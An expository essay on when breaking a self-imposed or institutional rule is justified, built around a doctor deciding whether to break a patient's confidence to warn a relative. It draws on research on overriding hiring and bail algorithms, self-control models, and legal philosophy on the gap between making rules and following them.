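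Meehl worried that clinicians would see exceptions, his "broken legs", everywhere. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, which reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies comparing clinicians with formulas favoured the clinician. Many of the others may have been draws, and these comparisons differ from the doctor's situation because she begins with a rule and wants to depart from it once. Economists have since studied people closer to her position, who had a good rule in front of them and were free to override it.

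*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that had introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst). The ratings were useful, as new workers stayed about 25% longer after a firm adopted the test, in jobs where the typical employee left after 99 days. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire the people they preferred. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant and left a better-rated one unhired. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires after testing began, managers made on average 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

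Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points), the workers hired stayed for 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones chosen ahead of them, though this estimate is imprecise. Yellow and green applicants passed over for red ones stayed 12–14% longer than the red ones.

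Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where every green applicant had turned the job down. But the pattern remained when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. In the firms that measured output per hour, they found no sign that managers were choosing people who would work faster but leave sooner. They warn, however, that a manager's own impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs. The comparisons are also averages, so many individual exceptions may have been right.

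Some people may also be much better at making exceptions than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) had enough cases to test this by assessing decision-makers individually. Its subjects were 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States, who decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm estimated this risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases, and in over half of the cases where it recommended detention.

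Lenient judges release more risky people, so a simple count of what went wrong would make them look incompetent. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The harder problem was that defendants in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the decisions of other judges who had seen similar defendants.

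On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by overriding it on the toss of a coin. The 10% who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode it about as often, but they made better use of facts that it left out. In a survey, they reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges reported giving more weight to demographic facts such as race. The less successful judges were also more easily swayed by irrelevant events, and detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

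A ban on overrides would therefore have improved the decisions of most of these judges and worsened those of a few. A judge could not have told which group she was in from her experience or from how often she disagreed with the algorithm.

Research on doctors is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which most departures from treatment guidelines had no basis in measurable differences between patients. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people did, perhaps because they knew more.

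All these rules are about predictions or treatments, and a moral rule such as "keep every secret" is cruder. The bail algorithm uses a defendant's age, criminal record and pending charges, whereas the rule of secrecy ignores everything about Steve and Kate, so a thoughtful person should find it easier to improve on. But she has far less opportunity to learn than the researchers, who had thousands of cases with which to estimate what would have happened if a judge had decided differently. The doctor may meet a patient like Steve only a few times in her career, and if she stays silent she will not find out what would have happened if she had spoken. She cannot calculate her own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and has to guess them from the records of people like her.

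### When one answer is more convenient

The managers and judges had no obvious personal stake in most of their exceptions, so evidence for Moore's point about desire has to come from people who stand to gain. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, used a dictator game, an experiment in which one person decides how much money another will receive. A player could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or choose $5 for each of them (Marginal Revolution, *Moral Wiggle Room*, 2006). Most players chose the equal split when they knew these figures.

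In another version, players did not know at first how their choice would affect the other person, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. Many chose not to, and fair choices became less common. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this with a double-blind experiment. Dana and colleagues also ran a version in which two players decided together, and the third person received the low payment only if both chose selfishly. Each player was then much more likely to make the selfish choice.

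The players who left the button alone avoided a fact that might have made the selfish choice harder to justify, rather than miscalculating. Someone who is considering an exception can do the same. The man in Smart and Williams who wants the better paid job may never ask how the other employer would manage without him. His conclusion may follow from the facts he has collected, and going over the reasoning again will not protect him, because the fault is in what he chose not to look up.

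Moore assumes that people want to break the rule, but the doctor may want to keep it. Telephoning Kate would mean a distressing conversation, an angry patient and perhaps a complaint to the medical council, so silence is much easier. She might put off checking how early in life people with this disease can develop cancer because she suspects that the answer would oblige her to call. Bias is a reason to distrust whichever conclusion is more comfortable, and sometimes the more comfortable one is that the rule applies as usual. Her colleagues may not correct her either. As *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out, people find it much easier to hold on to a biased belief when all their peers share it.

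### Knowing and feeling sure

Suppose the doctor has read all this research and still feels sure that telling Kate would do more good. The research is evidence about the doctor's reliability, not about Kate or the disease. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, and they disagree about how much it should change the view of someone who has in fact reasoned well.

Imagine a doctor who works out the dose of a drug at the end of a thirty-hour shift, checks her arithmetic and gets the same answer. She then learns that doctors who are this tired get one dose in five wrong and feel just as confident when they do. (The philosopher David Christensen has discussed a similar case.) She now has reason to doubt her answer, even though her arithmetic, if correct, proves that the dose is right, because she would feel equally certain if she had made a mistake. She should ask a rested colleague to do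 the calculation. Checking it a third time herself would help much less, because she is still tired.

The same reasoning applies to a doctor who feels sure that she has found an exception. In the worked example she feels sure 585 times and is right 90 times. It would be odd to say that she *knew* even in those 90 cases, since she could not tell them apart from the 495 mistakes, and a true belief reached by an unreliable method hardly counts as knowledge. Cases in which a doctor knows that breaking the rule is better are therefore rarer than cases in which it is better.

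Moore's conclusion that we never know is still too strong. Suppose the doctor's surgery is on fire and a firefighter asks her whether anyone is in the back room. A patient is there, and he has asked the doctor to tell no one that he sees her. She knows that telling the firefighter will do more good than keeping the patient's secret. As with Meehl's broken leg, the decisive fact is plain, other people could verify it, and nobody needs a long chain of predictions to see what follows.

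Kate's case is harder to judge than the fire, but much easier than most forecasts about other people's lives. The doctor is sure of the medical facts, but less certain how Steve would react and how many other patients would hear about it and stay away. She could describe the case, without names, to a doctor in another town and ask for a judgement before revealing which answer she favours. She could also check whether clinics that warn relatives have lost patients. Either step might show that she is wrong or give her good reason to be more confident. Evidence about reliability can support breaking a rule as well as keeping it. For example, a judge who learned that she was among the successful 10% would make worse decisions if she began to defer to the algorithm.

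Distrusting one's own judgement helps only because that judgement might be wrong. In a mistaken exception, a doctor who demands strong evidence or a very large gain may avoid a harm she cannot see. Distrust can also help someone under temptation, if she remembers in time how pressure affects her. But in a true exception there is no mistake to avoid, and a doctor who keeps the secret because people in her position are usually wrong only does harm.

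Moore has a separate argument about a person who can "clearly discern" that breaking the rule would be advantageous. He expects other people to notice what her act has in common with ordinary wrongdoing and overlook the circumstances that justified it, so her example will encourage harmful breaches. He therefore thinks society may do well to punish her even though she acted rightly. But if the case is a true exception, she has already counted the effect of her example. Moore adds that approving of such an act once will probably make her readier to approve of it again in circumstances that do not justify it.

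## How exceptions weaken a rule over time

Moore warned that approving of one breach makes a person readier to approve of the next. This applies even to a doctor whose first breach was right. After telephoning Kate, she will go on hearing secrets, and she will already have broken a confidence once. If each exception makes the next a little easier, she could eventually stop keeping her rule after a series of breaches, none of which looked wrong at the time.

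### The price of a breach

Suppose that the doctor's disposition to keep secrets will do 1,000 points of good over the rest of her career, and that each breach destroys 1% of whatever remains. Her first breach then costs her 10 points. This is *d*, the loss through damage to her own disposition. If she has already subtracted any loss of trust from the gain, she should break the rule whenever the gain is more than 10. After *n* breaches, the price of the next one is

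10 × 0.99ⁿ.

After 50 breaches her disposition is worth about 605 points, and another breach would reduce that by about 6. She would now be right to tell a secret for a gain of 8 points, though telling the same secret would have been wrong at the start of her career, when she had more of a disposition to damage. Each breach reduces the damage the next one will do, so more and more cases will justify a breach, even if she never makes a mistake.

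The doctor's 50 breaches lost her 395 points in all, but each gained more than it lost, so together they gained more than 395. If she values the rule only for its results, and has counted correctly, she has no reason to regret the breaches, even though they have weakened her rule considerably.

The doctor does harm if she ignores the damage each exception does to the rule. A loss of 1% is easy to round down to nothing, especially when the person who would benefit is sitting in front of her. If she makes 50 exceptions that each gain 5 points, she gains 250 points and loses 395, even though each exception seemed to do some good. Counting the damage would have prevented this, but it still allows an exception when the gain is larger than the damage. If telling Kate is worth 200 points, the doctor should accept the 10-point loss and phone her.

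These figures are invented, and they assume the damage is permanent. Perhaps a year of keeping secrets repairs it. A doctor who makes one exception a year would then lose less than 10 each time, and the loss would hardly shrink from one exception to the next. The damage may also depend on the kind of breach. Warning a patient's daughter about a disease probably damages a doctor's discretion less than telling a story about a patient to entertain a dinner party.

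A single exception could also destroy the whole disposition at once. Railton writes in a footnote to *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* that it may then not be possible to call the exceptional act right after all. In the example, the doctor would lose all 1,000 points by breaking the rule, so a gain of 300 would be far too small to justify it, and her case would not be a true exception.

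This helps only where one act would have that effect. An alcoholic who has relapsed four times, each time after a single drink, has good evidence that another drink would cause a relapse. The doctor has no comparable evidence that one call to Kate would turn her into a gossip. Railton does not rely on such cases. In his main example, a man visits his unhappy wife when he could have done more good by giving the fare to charity, and Railton supposes that staying at home this once would not have changed the man's character.

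### Why one choice becomes a test of the rest

So far this section has treated the damage as gradual wear. In *The Dangers of Willpower* (1999), the psychiatrist George Ainslie argues instead that breaking a rule weakens it by changing what the person expects of herself. His explanation starts from how people value rewards they have to wait for.

In the standard economic model, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with every day of delay. Economists call this exponential discounting. Ainslie and other researchers found that value falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after that, following a hyperbola:

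value = amount / (1 + *k* × delay).

A higher *k* means a more impatient person. Suppose *k* is 1 per day and someone can have 50 now or 100 in a day and a half. The 100 is worth only 100/2.5, or 40, to her now, so she takes the 50. Three days earlier she would have valued them at 12.5 and about 18.2, and planned to wait. Her preference switches half a day before the 50 becomes available. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (2022), a study of cigarette smokers, gives an example with longer delays: a person may prefer $500 now to $1,000 in a year, but prefer $1,000 in two years to $500 in one. Hyperbolic discounting can therefore produce temptation just because the smaller reward is close, without any change in the facts or in the person's character.

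Now suppose that she faces the same choice five times, three days apart, and thinks about all five together. At the moment of the first choice, she values them like this:

| | Now | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 50 every time | 50.00 | 12.50 | 7.14 | 5.00 | 3.85 | 78.49 |
| Wait for 100 every time | 40.00 | 18.18 | 11.76 | 8.70 | 6.90 | 85.54 |

Waiting has the higher total, about 85.5 to 78.5. Taking the money is worth more only in the first column, where the 50 is immediate, and the other four columns outweigh that advantage. Adding up a series would not change the choice of someone who discounted exponentially, because every later pair would be a scaled-down copy of the first, so the option worth more in the first pair would also have the higher total.

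Ainslie thinks willpower works largely this way. A person adopts a personal rule, such as a diet or a monthly budget, and then treats each choice as a test case for the whole series. A single piece of chocolate hardly matters by itself, but a dieter comes to see eating it as a sign that her diet, which does matter, will fail.

When she thinks "just this once", she treats the present choice as separate from the series. If she could take the 50 now and wait on the other four occasions, she would value that at about 95.5, more than either row of the table. But three days later she will be offered another immediate 50, and making an exception will be just as attractive. If she makes one every time, she ends up with the first row, the worst of the three results.

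So her rule lasts only while she believes that today's choice affects the later ones. With these figures, she will wait only if she thinks that giving in today would make her at least 59 percentage points more likely to give in on each of the other days. Ainslie compares her on different days to the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do badly if both cheat. Expecting to give in can also be self-fulfilling. If she thinks she will give in next time whatever she does now, holding out today won't help her later, so she is again choosing between 50 and 40.

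People seem to learn to treat one choice as a precedent for the next. Ainslie reports that pigeons also wait for the larger reward more often when their choices come in a series, but the improvement is small and they do not seem to treat their choices as precedents.

### Clear exceptions and vague ones

If precedent holds a rule together, an exception does more harm when it is hard to tell apart from the next case. Ainslie contrasts giving up heroin with eating less. The line between some heroin and none is obvious, whereas a dieter has to decide at every meal how much is too much. Each week she can find a plausible reason to eat slightly more, until the diet is useless and she can't say when she broke it.

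The doctor could make an exception for "patients who refuse to warn a relative at risk of a treatable inherited disease", or for "cases where telling would do much more good". Either would let her telephone Kate. They differ when the unfaithful husband's wife sits crying in the surgery. This case doesn't involve an inherited disease, so the narrow exception doesn't apply. But the broad one gives the doctor an excuse to tell the wife, because at that moment telling her seems to do much more good. The pressure that tempts the doctor to tell also distorts her judgement of whether the broad exception applies.

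A clear boundary also has a drawback. Ainslie observes that a spendthrift may be more likely to overspend on holiday because a holiday is too unlike the rest of the year to set a precedent. Someone who gives in may also draw a boundary afterwards to keep her confidence in the rest of her rule. She decides that she can't resist a cigarette after meals, or can't keep her temper with incompetent clerks, and stops trying. Ainslie calls such an area a "lapse district", after the vice districts that Victorian cities tolerated. A clear exception therefore protects the rule outside its boundary but more or less gives it up inside. The doctor wants this in cases like Kate's, but the smoker loses the rule's help in resisting cigarettes after meals.

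Ainslie also warns that rules that are easy to check tend to displace rules that would do more good. "Eat what you will be glad of afterwards" would be an excellent rule if anyone could enforce it, but a strict calorie count is much easier to enforce, and it can take over the life of someone with anorexia. Similarly, a doctor always knows whether she has kept the rule "never tell", so she may cling to it even when she knows Kate will suffer.

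Ainslie built his model to explain temptation, and applying it makes sense for a person whose preference will shift back. In a true exception, the preference doesn't shift. The doctor wanted to telephone Kate last week and will still think it right in a year. If she adds up five cases like Kate's, each with a gain of 200 points, she gets 1,000 points in favour of telling. She would get a different answer if she grouped Kate's secret with hundreds of ordinary ones and compared telling them all with keeping them all, but she has no reason to group them if she can distinguish the cases.

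The model doesn't help with mistaken exceptions either. A doctor who consistently overestimates the gain from breaking the rule in a single case will also overestimate the total gain over the series.

### What a lapse tells the person who makes it

Ainslie says less about why one lapse should change what a person expects of herself. *Willpower and Personal Rules*, by the economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004), explains this with two assumptions. People do not know how strong their will is until temptation tests it, and later they remember what they did but can't accurately remember how strong the temptation felt. A person therefore judges her willpower from her record, much as an outsider would, and a lapse lowers her opinion of it.

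The doctor may keep a rule because she fears learning that she can't. Suppose that staying silent while the wife cries causes her 30 points of strain, that the pressure of the moment makes this feel like 60, and that silence does 50 points of good. On this case alone, she would tell, because telling seems better by 10 points. But if she tells and remembers it, she will conclude that she can't keep a secret under pressure, and next time she won't try. She would then lose 20 points, the good of silence minus its actual strain. If she is certain to remember, the fear of losing 20 points outweighs the 10, and she stays silent. If there is only a 40% chance that she will remember, she expects to lose only 8 points, and she tells.

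A diary can therefore strengthen a rule even though it forbids nothing, because it makes lapses harder to forget. But a person who lapses has good reason not to record the lapse. Bénabou and Tirole show that a diary can still work if an honest entry takes little effort and a convincing false one takes a lot. The person then records the days she kept the rule, and can infer her lapses from the blank pages.

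The fear works best in someone who starts out fairly confident, because a person already convinced that she is weak has little reputation left to lose. Having behaved well only under compulsion doesn't help either. In the model, someone whose strict parents always forced her to hold out learns nothing about her own will, and may be less willing to test it as an adult. Similarly, a doctor who has kept secrets for twenty years purely out of fear of the medical council has learned little about whether he would keep them without that fear.

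Excuses complicate this. Even a strong-willed person should skip her daily run in a violent storm, and it would be rude rather than heroic to refuse a dessert that a host had made specially. So Bénabou and Tirole let circumstances vary. In their model, strong-willed people always hold out in ordinary circumstances and weak-willed people always give in when circumstances are hard. The other two situations produce four patterns:

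| Pattern | A weak-willed person in ordinary circumstances | A strong-willed person in hard circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | gives in | gives in |
| Flexible | holds out | gives in |
| Bright line | holds out | holds out |
| Compulsive | gives in | holds out |

The doctor would like to keep her secrets except when there is a genuine reason not to, and this flexible pattern is often the best. It can last if she can tell afterwards whether the reason was genuine. But if she can always find a plausible excuse, and excuses don't lower her confidence in herself, she will use one whenever she is tempted. She then has to treat a lapse with an excuse as a possible sign of weakness, and the flexible pattern breaks down.

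Bénabou and Tirole find that weak-willed and strong-willed people react to this in opposite ways. The weak-willed lose self-control, especially those who began with the best opinion of themselves, since they are readiest to believe their own excuses. The strong-willed become more rigid. A strong-willed person may hold out even when she knows it does more harm than good because, as Bénabou and Tirole put it, she is "so afraid of appearing weak" to herself. They have in mind misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. A doctor who stayed silent about Kate to prove to herself that she was not a gossip would be making the same mistake.

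The doctor may not need to prove her willpower. An act is a sign of weak will only if weakness would have led to it, and calling Kate is harder than staying silent. If anything, silence should make her doubt her willpower. Research on consumers supports the distinction between lapses and exceptions that a person stands by. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) found that most people do not consider choosing a treat over something more sensible a failure of self-control unless the choice goes against a long-term goal and they expect to regret it. If the doctor expects to be glad that she called, she is unlikely to remember the call as a lapse.

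But she may be fooling herself, and in ten years she won't be able to tell from memory. Before she calls, she could write down the facts that make the case exceptional, such as the 50% risk and Steve's refusal. When the next patient asks her to keep a difficult secret, she can compare the case with her notes instead of with a memory that has become more flattering. Bénabou and Tirole also discuss a rule of never looking for excuses, under which a person treats having searched for one as a sign that she had none. This rule resembles the philosopher Richard Holton's advice against reopening a resolution. It would keep the doctor from being swayed by the crying wife, but it would also have kept her from working out that Kate's case was different.

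### Experiments on series, lapses and spare days

The best evidence that people treat their choices as precedents comes from an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001), which Bénabou and Tirole describe. For each participant, the experimenters found two sums of money such that the participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. They then offered the first choice again, explaining that it would come up four more times at ten-day intervals and that participants could choose differently each time. After this explanation, 33% switched to waiting for the larger sum. When the experimenters added that the present choice was the best indication of all the later ones, 46% switched, though with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. When participants had to make one choice for the entire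 series, 84% switched.

The last figure is the most impressive but the least relevant to keeping a rule, because nobody in that group could make an exception. Nor could the 252 participants in *Choice bundling, unpacked* (Stein and Madden, 2021), who made single choices that fixed up to nine rewards. Such experiments test how people value a series of rewards. The 33% is better evidence about rules, because those participants could have taken the money "just this once", and two-thirds of the group kept taking it.

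Other results are mixed. A systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019), found that grouping choices made people more patient in three of four experiments. Some consumer researchers have proposed the opposite effect, in which people who see today's breakfast as one of several are more likely to choose the tasty, unhealthy one. This could happen because, in the figures above, a person who believes she will behave well from tomorrow values a treat today at 95.5, and thinking about the series reminds her how many later chances she has to behave well.

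All these experiments measure what people choose before they have broken a rule. There is weaker evidence that breaking a rule makes people more likely to break it again, as a slide requires. Ainslie points out that alcoholics lose control after a first drink so often that people once took it for a physical reflex, and he cites the psychologists Polivy and Herman on a similar loss of control among dieters. In the best-known experiments of this kind, dieters ate more ice cream if they had first drunk a milkshake, while non-dieters ate less after a milkshake. But the dieters drank the milkshake because an experimenter asked them to, so drinking it gave them no evidence about their willpower. They may have eaten more because they thought they had already ruined that day's diet. The experiments also measured only one afternoon's eating, so they don't show whether the dieters had given up dieting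 a month later.

Records of behaviour outside the laboratory have a different weakness, which is that repeated lapses don't show that the first caused the later ones. People with weak wills lapse more often from the start, so someone who has lapsed once is more likely than average to lapse again even if the first lapse had no effect on her. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledged in 2004 that no study had directly tested whether people keep to their rules because they care about their reputation with themselves.

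If lapses do harm mainly by making people feel that they have failed, allowing for a few in advance should help. Sharif and Shu (2017) tested this by paying people to do a tedious online task every day for a week, with a bonus for reaching a goal. Of those who had to do the task on all seven days, 21% reached the goal. Of those with an easier goal of five days, 26% did. A third group had a goal of seven days but could skip two in an emergency, and 53% of them succeeded, although they too needed to work only five days. A person with two spare days still aims for seven and is reluctant to use the spare days, but she has not failed if she misses one.

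A reserve of this kind suits someone under temptation, who can expect a few bad days but can't say when they will come. It suits the doctor less well, because the number of patients like Steve doesn't depend on how many breaches she allows herself. If she allowed herself two a year, she would have to leave the third daughter unwarned, and in a year with fewer such patients she might be tempted to use a spare breach to tell a secret just because she wanted to.

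## Why it can be right to make a rule and right to break it

So far the doctor has followed a rule she set for herself. Legal philosophers usually study rules that one person makes and another has to follow, such as a speed limit or a statute on wills. They noticed that a rule-maker can be right to refuse an exception that a follower would be right to make, even when the two have the same aims. Suppose a medical council makes the rule of secrecy, and the council and the doctor both value it only for its results.

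### Entrenched generalisations

A rule applies to a whole class of cases, and its purpose may not fit all of them. Legislators set the minimum driving age at sixteen to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but they know that some fifteen-year-olds would drive well and some adults drive badly. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, calls a rule over-inclusive where it covers cases that its purpose does not, as when "no dogs allowed" keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant. A rule is under-inclusive where it leaves out cases that its purpose covers, as when the same rule does not keep out a bear. The council's rule is over-inclusive in Kate's case, because it is meant to protect people's health and keeping it puts hers at risk.

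Schauer describes several ways of treating such a rule. A particularist treats it as transparent, or as a rule of thumb. He follows the rule's purpose and drops the rule when the two conflict. Other people entrench the rule, or treat it as binding, which means that they take the rule itself as a reason to act, even where its purpose gives them none. A "rule-sensitive particularist" falls between these. He decides each case on all its merits, but counts the value of having the rule among them. Schauer gives sophisticated act consequentialism as an example. The doctor is also a rule-sensitive particularist if she telephones Kate whenever the gain *g* is more than the damage to trust, *t*, plus the damage to her own disposition, *d*.

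Schauer's definition tells us what people do when they entrench a rule, and leaves open whether they have good reason to do it.

### Raz on when to follow someone else's judgement

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz tried to explain what such a reason could be. Kate's health and Steve's trust are first-order reasons, which are ordinary reasons for or against an act. Raz argued that people can also have exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Ann hears late in the evening about an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she refuses without deciding whether the investment is a good one. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own opinion of the investment, though it does not make the investment any worse. She may still think about the investment as much as she likes, since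 an exclusionary reason limits only what she acts on.

Raz's usual condition for obeying an authority is that a person will conform better to the reasons she already has by following its directives than by acting on her own judgement. Almeida Ribeiro (2018) explains in *Between Legality and Anarchy* that an authority can meet this condition by being an expert who is better placed than the follower to weigh those reasons. This suits the doctor, because she needn't value obedience for its own sake. If the council has studied thousands of breaches and she has met three patients like Steve, she may do more good by obeying the council than by deciding for herself. She should then let the council's rule replace her own calculation. If she instead counted the rule as one more reason for silence, she would count Steve's trust twice, because the council has already allowed for that trust in making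 the rule.

### Alexander's gap

Suppose doctors ask the council for an exception: "unless telling would do more good". The council estimates that doctors will use it in 100 cases. In 15 of them, telling will do 20 points more good than not telling. In the other 85, the doctor will be wrong, and each mistake will do 10 points of harm. The exception would gain 300 points and lose 850, so the council is right to refuse it. But if Kate's case is one of the 15, and her doctor knows it, telephoning Kate gains 20 points, after allowing for the effect on other doctors and patients. The call would cause none of the 850 points of harm, so the doctor is right to make it.

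*The Gap* (Alexander, 1991) describes this mismatch. People may have good reason to make a rule without an exception, and also good reason to act as if the exception were there. The council may even be right to punish the doctor, because leniency would encourage the 85. Alexander considers this gap the central problem of rules and of law. In a talk reported by Harvard Law School, he said that omniscient gods could live by the single law "do the right thing", but that people need rules because they are not omniscient.

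Alexander's argument depends on people being fallible, but if doctors are too unreliable to judge exceptions, a council of doctors may be too unreliable to write the rule. Alexander answers that the rule-makers may have more expertise or better conditions for deciding. A committee with statistics and several months to think may estimate the effects of a policy better than one doctor can estimate the effects of a telephone call.

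Alexander still held this view thirty-five years later, in *A Wonderful Professional Relationship Surpassed Only by a Personal One* (2026). He calls the gap "ineliminable" and recalls an example from his work with Schauer. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the United States Supreme Court ruled that Black people could not be citizens and that Congress could not restrict slavery as it had. Abraham Lincoln refused to treat the Court's reasoning as binding. Alexander and Schauer saw no inconsistency in saying that the Court was right, from its own perspective, to demand Lincoln's obedience and that Lincoln was morally right to disobey.

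### Why "follow me unless" undermines itself

The council could try to close the gap by writing rule-sensitive particularism into the rule: "Keep every secret, unless the reasons for keeping it, including the value of having this rule, are outweighed." A doctor who obeyed this would telephone Kate, and a doctor whose breach would damage a valuable rule would stay silent. Alexander argues that such a rule would be worth almost nothing:

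1. A rule does good by getting people to act differently from how they would have acted on their own judgement.
2. The new rule tells each doctor to act on her own judgement of all the reasons.
3. It therefore changes almost nothing that doctors do, and has almost no value as a rule.
4. So when a doctor comes to weigh "the value of having this rule", she finds almost nothing to weigh.

The clause meant to protect the rule has no effect, and doctors again decide case by case and make all the mistakes the council wanted to prevent. A rule-sensitive particularist therefore needs somebody to have made a blunter rule, such as "keep every secret". She can respect the value of that rule only because it does not prescribe her own way of deciding.

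### A presumption in favour of the rule

Schauer thinks that legal systems such as the American one treat many rules as presumptions, meaning that officials follow a rule unless the reasons against doing so are especially strong. Alexander represents this as adding a weight *w* to the reasons for following the rule.

Suppose *w* is 10 and a patient will not tell his brother about a mild inherited condition. The doctor counts everything, including damage to trust and to the rule, and the balance favours telling by 6 points. Since 6 is less than 10, the presumption requires silence. But the 6 already includes every reason for silence, so the reasons on balance support telling. The table compares a doctor who applies the presumption with one who follows the balance of reasons.

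| Balance in favour of telling | With a presumption of 10 | On the balance of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | keeps the secret | keeps the secret |
| 6 | keeps the secret | tells |
| 15 | tells | tells |

The presumption makes a difference only when the balance is between 0 and 10, and in every such case it leads to the worse result. The doctor has already counted any real benefit of keeping the rule, so the 10 points give her no further reason for silence. Lowering the weight *w* narrows the range, but the range disappears only when *w* is zero, and then there is no presumption.

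A defender who treats the 10 points as a margin for error, like the higher threshold that suits a doctor who tends to overestimate gains, is changing the example. If the true figure is −4, the balance of reasons does favour silence, but in the example the true figure is 6.

In *The Rules of Jurisprudence*, his reply to Alexander and other critics, Schauer argues for the margin when one person imposes it on another. People who decide for themselves tend to undervalue the benefits of having rules, so whoever designs their job may want them to give rules more weight than they would choose to. Schauer imagines officials who must follow the rules unless doing so would produce horrors like those tried at Nuremberg. These officials would nearly always act as if the rules were absolute. Hooker's rule about disasters works similarly.

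### Promises, secrecy, myths and punishment

If the doctor had a moral reason to obey the council simply because it is the council, that reason might tip the balance towards silence. Schauer (1992), in *The Questions of Authority*, observes that most officials, unlike most citizens, have freely sworn to uphold the law, and an oath is a kind of promise. Alexander doubts that a promise can create such a reason. He argues that someone who promises to steal even a dime does not become obliged to steal it, however many people she promises. He also cites the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's point that a bad law may give people no more moral reason to obey when a democracy enacts it than when a dictator does. A doctor who thinks her oath binds her whatever the results does not face the problem, because she is not keeping the rule for its results.

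Alexander mentions three other remedies. One is to give the public one rule and officials another. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a society in which the two groups live in separate soundproof rooms. The public hears that threats are no excuse for committing a crime, so people resist threats as long as they can. Judges hear that they should acquit anyone who gave in to a terrible threat. Similarly, the council could publish "keep every secret" and privately tell its officers not to punish doctors who break the rule for good reason. But once Kate's doctor goes unpunished, other doctors will hear about it, and the 85 who would misjudge an exception will expect the same treatment.

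Another remedy is self-deception, or a myth that the rule has more authority than it does. Doctors who believed secrecy to be sacred would not look for exceptions. Almeida Ribeiro reports Alexander's objections that the people who spread the myth still face the gap, and that those who believe the myth may stop believing it.

The council could also make punishment automatic. Sherwin (2016) points out in *The Importance of 'The Gap'* that a credible threat changes the follower's reasons, so it might close the gap. But the threat is hard to keep credible, because the officer who has to carry out the punishment will see from the doctor's file that she saved a girl from cancer. Alexander thinks people find it hard to punish someone for doing what they admit was right, even when they understand why the punishment would do good. The officer may also be right to disobey the instruction to punish,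 while her superiors may be right to punish her for disobeying, and so on up the hierarchy. Alexander calls the arrangement "highly unstable" because it requires people to act repeatedly against what they can see is best.

Schauer suggested that officials punish people for breaking a rule only when the act seems unjustified to the officials. This is easier to accept, but Alexander objects that more people would then break the rule when they shouldn't, expecting officials to agree with them. Officials would also have to punish people who had made honest mistakes.

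### Living with the gap

In his reply, Schauer agrees that the gap is "essentially unbridgeable" and says he never meant to close it. He argues that rule-makers and rule-followers have different responsibilities. If a court knows that conscientious police officers tend to undervalue the protections owed to suspects, it has good moral reason to get officers to give up their own judgement, even if each officer, from her own position, would be wrong to give it up.

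Others are more hopeful. Katz and Sandroni (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, suggest that the gap might yet close, and Franck suspects that it is a starker problem in theory than in practice. Almeida Ribeiro, a judge of Portugal's Constitutional Court, thinks people can reduce it to "a manageable size". He points out that reasons to defer to an expert are conditional. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. New York's statutes on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the property. The legislature had ordinary wills in mind, so the court had little reason to defer to its expertise in this case. Other reasons for following rules, such as certainty and equal treatment, apply even in strange cases, but a judge can weigh them against injustice.

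Almeida Ribeiro believes such cases are a tolerable fraction of those the law governs, though he gives no figures. He expects Alexander to call his view rule-sensitive particularism, and the description seems fair. If he is right about how common such cases are, the council can usually rely on its rule, and officials will seldom have to punish anyone for doing right. But the doctor is already in one of these cases, so their rarity does not help her decide what to do about Kate.

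### When one person makes the rule and has to follow it

The same conflict can arise without a council, when the doctor makes the rule for herself. Before she meets Steve, she considers whether to allow exceptions. She expects to misjudge them more often than not, so she resolves never to tell a secret. A year later she learns about Kate. She was right to adopt the rule, but she would now be right to break it. Sherwin draws the same conclusion from Alexander's argument, that it may be rational to adopt a rule and irrational, in some sense, to follow it in a particular case.

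The doctor is worse off than the council in one respect, because her private rule may not survive her breaking it. The council's rule still stands after she breaks it, since other doctors continue to follow it. Michael Moore (1991), in *Three Concepts of Rules*, notes that on Schauer's account a generalisation is a rule only for someone who treats it as a reason to act. Nobody else follows the doctor's private rule, so on this account it stops being a rule if she stops treating it as a reason.

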